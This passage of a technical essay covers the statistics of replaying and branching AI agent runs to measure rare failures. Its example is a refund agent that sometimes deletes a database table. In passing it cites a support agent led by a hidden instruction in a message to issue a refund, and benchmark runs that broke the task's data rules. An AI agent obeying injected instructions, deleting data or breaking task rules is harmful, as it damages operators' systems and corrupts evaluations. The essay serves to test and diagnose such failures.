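*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) repeated a single task far more often, running each pairing of three agent programs and two open models 52 times. The agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores within a pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. In comparisons of three runs of one agent with three of another on the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

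Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules. At that rate, three runs have only a 9% chance of including a violation. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five trials per task. But a failure that happens once in 50 runs would appear in a set of five only about 10% of the time.

### Small mismatches over forty turns

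If a tester wants an exact repetition, even a small chance of a mismatch at each turn is a problem. Suppose the model repeats its recorded action with probability 0.98 at each turn, provided that everything before it has matched. The chance that all 40 turns match is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45.

| Chance that one turn matches | All 40 turns match | All 60 turns match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 45% | 30% |
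| 99% | 67% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 94% |

For a 95% chance of repeating all 40 turns, each turn would have to match 99.87% of the time. This is a good reason to supply the recorded prefix instead of asking the model to produce it again. Mismatches can then start only at turn 41, and if each turn matches 98% of the time, a 20-turn continuation has a 67% chance of matching throughout.

An average match rate can also hide a turn that rarely matches. If 39 of 40 turns always match and the other matches only 20% of the time, the average is 98%, but all 40 match in only 20% of runs. For a given average, the chance that every turn matches is highest when the rates are equal, so the tester should look at the rate for each turn.

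It also matters whether a match rate is for tokens or whole turns. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes inference as nearly deterministic, citing Karvonen and colleagues' match rate of over 98%. That rate is for single tokens. A turn contains many tokens, so whole turns would match much less often.

### Measuring the noise with null replays

In a null replay, the tester restores the agent and changes nothing. With the original seed, any difference comes from the restore, the environment or the server's arithmetic. With new seeds, the model's ordinary variation also contributes. To separate the model's effects from the environment's, the tester can return recorded tool results, or use tools that always give the same answer to the same call, as *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) does.

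The action-match rate is the share of turns where the replayed agent takes the recorded action. The tester can measure it by giving the model the recorded history before each turn and comparing the model's reply with the log, without running the command. That way, one early mismatch doesn't make the later turns count as mismatches.

The rate depends on what counts as the same action. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites measurements on six models in which repeated runs averaged about 0.87 similarity in the order of tools but 0.69 in their arguments. For the refund agent, an extra space in a database command shouldn't count as a mismatch, but a different table name should.

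*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) shows why a tester needs this baseline. The experiment tested what happens when a different model takes over a coding agent's run. Gonuguntla went back to points 30% and 70% of the way through each run, rebuilt the sandbox by re-execution, and started two branches at temperature zero. The original model continued one branch as a control, and a different model continued the other.

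| Early branches | First action differs with the new model | First action differs with the same model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B replaced by Qwen3-14B | 73.9% | 35.2% | 38.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B replaced by Qwen3-4B | 76.7% | 5.6% | 71.1 points |

In the controls, the smaller model often failed to repeat its own first action. The rebuilt sandboxes probably didn't cause this, because 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returned the same success or error code as before. Without the controls, the two changes would seem to have almost the same effect.

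The outcome changed between solved and unsolved in five of the branches with a new model and in none of the 359 controls. The control result is weak evidence that controls keep the same outcome. The models solved at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs, so few controls could have gone from solved to unsolved.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score repairs against a control. They ask a model to diagnose a failed run in a simulated online shop and propose one replacement action. They then restore the shop to the moment before the original action, run the new one and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also run five continuations after the agent's original action. The score is the repair's success rate minus the placebo's. The best model's repairs raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo.

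The test cases are unusually stable because a failure qualified only if at least two of three fresh attempts failed and at most one of the five placebo continuations succeeded. This rule makes repairs easy to recognise, but it would exclude the refund agent's deletion, which rarely happens again.

For the refund agent, the whole procedure is:

1. Restore the sandbox after turn 40 and check it against the log. The deletion rate alone won't reveal a bad restore, because a live model may repair the damage, as it did in the Crab experiments.
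2. Run null replays, with the original seed if the server accepts one, and record the action-match rate for each turn.
3. Run two groups of unchanged branches with new seeds. Their deletion rates should differ only by chance.
4. Decide what counts as a deletion, what size of difference matters and how many branches to run.
5. Run changed and unchanged branches in mixed order, restoring both groups in the same way.
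6. Report the difference with its margin of error, the action-match rates and any branches left out.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proposes the stricter rule that nobody should report an effect smaller than the differences that null replays produce. This is sensible for a claim about a single run. When a tester compares rates, though, more branches reduce the random noise, so a small effect can still become clear. More branches can't correct a systematic error, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* also cautions. For example, if the restored database has too few old rows, the rate estimated from 10,000 branches will have very little random error but will still be wrong.

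### Twelve deletions against five

The deletion rates of 12% and 5% differ by 7 points. For two groups of n independent branches, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With n = 100, this is about 3.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.7 to 14.7 points.

The interval includes zero, so chance could explain the result. It also includes 14 points, so the result doesn't show that the new line is useless. With 125 branches in each group and the same rates, the interval would just have excluded zero. But a tester who plans for 125 has only about an even chance of getting an interval that excludes zero, even if the true difference is 7 points.

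Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a common approximation for planning. The number of runs needed in each group is

16 × variance / difference²,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 12% and 5%, the average variance is 0.077, so the tester needs about 250 branches in each group.

Rare failures need many more branches. If the deletion rate is 1 in 50 and the new line halves it, the tester needs about 2,360 branches in each group to detect the improvement. The 149 branches calculated earlier are only enough to see at least one deletion.

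### Branches that share a prefix

These calculations treat every branch as an independent observation. That is correct if the tester is asking only about one saved state, such as the refund agent after turn 40. If the tester wants to know how often the agent deletes tables in general, branches from the same prefix are not fully independent, because they share the same old rows, failing test and earlier decisions.

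Suppose the tester takes ten prefixes from different runs and starts ten branches from each. If the outcomes of two branches from the same prefix have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 branches are worth

100 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 18

independent runs. More branches from the same ten prefixes hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 20. More prefixes help a great deal.

| Prefixes | Branches from each | Equivalent independent runs |
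|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 20 | 5 | 33 |
| 50 | 2 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.5 is high for a rare failure. In the earlier example, half the risky states led to a deletion 1 time in 25 and the other half never did. The correlation there is only about 0.02, so 100 branches from ten prefixes give about as much information as 84 independent runs. The tester therefore has to estimate the correlation from the results.

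To test the new line, the tester can start changed and unchanged branches from every prefix, calculate the difference between the two groups for each prefix, and treat the ten differences as the data. Whatever makes one prefix riskier than another affects both groups, so it cancels out. Gonuguntla follows the same principle by keeping all the branches from one task together when calculating margins of error.

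### Finding the turn that caused the deletion

An agent can decide on a harmful action at an earlier turn than the one that carries it out. *Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation, so blaming the refund step would miss the decision before it.

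*Causal Agent Replay* tests each step by keeping everything before it, having the same model choose that step again, and letting the agent continue. It repeats this many times, then compares the rate of bad endings with the original outcome.

Redrawing one step also changes all the later ones, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the failure. Redrawing turn 5 of the refund run would nearly always save the table, but only because the agent gets another chance at turn 41. The tool therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by a statistically significant amount. Here it picks turn 41, because the table is already gone by turn 42.

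The turn the rule picks can depend on how many branches the tester runs. Suppose that at turn 38 the agent wrote a plan to delete the table, and that it follows such plans 95% of the time. If 19 of 20 branches from turn 41 delete the table, a bootstrap interval, the kind the tool uses for differences, still includes zero change, so the rule would pick an earlier turn, probably 38. If 190 of 200 branches delete it, the interval excludes zero change, and the rule picks turn 41.

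Testing one step at a time also fails when a bad outcome needs two mistakes. *Causal Agent Replay* handles this with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. One of its tests is a synthetic run that ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, each with a probability of 30%:

- If the tool redraws both steps, the run fails 9% of the time.
- If it keeps one mistake and redraws the other step, the run fails 30% of the time.
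- If it keeps both mistakes, the run always fails.

Either mistake raises the failure rate by 21 points when added first and by 70 when added second. The average is 45.5 points for each step, or 91 for the two together. The tool's estimates were 44 and 45 points for these steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect.

These tests show that the calculations work when the right answer is known. The validation used only synthetic processes, and the demonstrations used mock tools, so it is still unknown how well the method finds causes in real agent runs.

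### Giving both branches the same random numbers

Mahale uses a chain of four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1, to show how serious the problem of redrawing later steps can be. The second step is a retrieval, and the fourth copies its value 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth values. The first and third steps have no effect.

Suppose the retrieval and the fourth step both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. Redrawing the retrieval and everything after it lowers the expected outcome to 0.5. Redrawing from the useless first step lowers it to 0.5 too, because the retrieval comes later and gets redrawn as well, so no number of repetitions would distinguish the two steps.

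Reusing the original run's random numbers for all the later steps solves this. Redrawing the first step then has an effect of exactly zero, and the effect of the retrieval is still −0.5.

But a step can be harmful even when its measured effect is zero. In about one run in ten, the fourth step produces the opposite of the retrieval's value. If the run is replayed with the same random numbers, the fourth step will again produce the opposite value, whatever the retrieval produces. The retrieval's value and the fourth step's value then always average 0.5, so the retrieval seems to have no effect.

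Mahale also compared this method with the rule from *Causal Agent Replay* on 60 runs of the chain. The rule picked the fourth step every time, while with shared random numbers the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 runs. Mahale doesn't call either answer wrong. The rule finds the point where the outcome became fixed, and shared random numbers find the step whose own choice made the difference. In the example with a plan, the first might be turn 41 and the second turn 38.

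Shared random numbers can also make the test of the new instruction more precise. Suppose the tester runs the 200 branches as 100 pairs, and the unchanged branch deletes the table in every pair where the changed branch does. Then both branches delete it in 5 pairs, and only the unchanged branch does in another 7. The difference is still 7 points, but its 95% interval is now 2.0 to 12.0 points instead of −0.7 to 14.7.

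Real pairs won't match this well. The new line changes the model's probabilities, so the same random number can select a different token, and after that the two agents read different text.

Mahale calculated how often the two branches' tokens would agree. The best possible method, maximal coupling, makes them agree with probability 1 − TV, where TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the branches' token probabilities. With 32 possible tokens and a TV of about 0.18, they agreed 82% of the time. With a simpler method, which uses one random number to pick from the same ordered list of tokens, they agreed 41% of the time. With up to 100,000 possible tokens, agreement under the simpler method fell as low as 0.4% in some cases, while agreement under maximal coupling stayed at 82%. But maximal coupling requires both branches' probabilities for every token, which providers of hosted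 models may not supply.

These results come from synthetic probability distributions, not a language model. Mahale planned an experiment on a real agent system but did not have one available, and published the plan without results.

Others have shared random numbers between real language models by reusing the random amount the sampler adds to each token's score. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records these amounts and reuses them after changing the prompt. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same amounts for two sizes of Llama. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains why this keeps replies similar. If the sampler picked token A when the probabilities of A and B were 60% and 40%, it will pick A again with the same random amounts when they are 70% and 30%. But these methods compare pieces of text, and an agent's tool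 results can make two branches differ much more.

### Does determinism hide rare failures?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making deterministic inference the default for running and testing language models. It argues that a model defines a range of possible replies, and that a single fixed reply hides both its abilities and its rare failures. A harmful reply with a probability of 1% has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, but a test that always takes the most probable token may never show it.

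If the refund agent's model gives DROP a probability of 2% and SELECT 98%, it picks SELECT every time at temperature zero. The tester could run 149 branches, see no deletions and wrongly conclude that the table is safe.

However, the "deterministic" setting in their experiments is temperature zero. Batch-invariant kernels only make the arithmetic repeatable, and random sampling can then be repeatable too, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. The tester can therefore keep the whole range of behaviour by giving each branch its own seed.

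| 149 branches, with DROP at 2% | Expected deletions | Can the tester repeat one branch? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero, deterministic server | 0 | Yes |
| Sampling with one seed for all branches, deterministic server | Usually 0, occasionally 149 | Yes |
| Sampling with a different seed for each branch, deterministic server | About 3 | Yes |
| Sampling without seeds, ordinary server | About 3 | No |

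The table assumes that this one choice decides whether the table survives, and that the sandbox and outside services are also repeatable.

There is good evidence that testing at temperature zero can give the wrong success rate. In an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero with one harness, and 34.4% and 19.2% with the other. Another model, Devstral 2, showed no clear difference, so testers can't apply the same correction to every model.

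Joshi and colleagues' own figures are weaker evidence because the values in their reasoning and safety tables are simulated, according to the captions. The safety table also compares one attempt with eight. In it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill gives a harmful reply to 3% of attack prompts at temperature zero, and at least one harmful reply in eight samples to 28% of them. If every prompt were equally risky, 28% over eight samples would mean only about 4% per sample, close to the rate at temperature zero. The rate per sample would be higher if the risk were concentrated in a few prompts.

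The objection therefore applies to testing at temperature zero or with a single seed, but not to repeatable sampling with many seeds. A deterministic server does remove the variation caused by rounding, but by the earlier estimate this would change a 2% deletion rate by only about 0.12 percentage points. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging and for checking that a change hasn't broken anything, but their general goal is a stable distribution of outcomes, which a tester also needs to count deletions.
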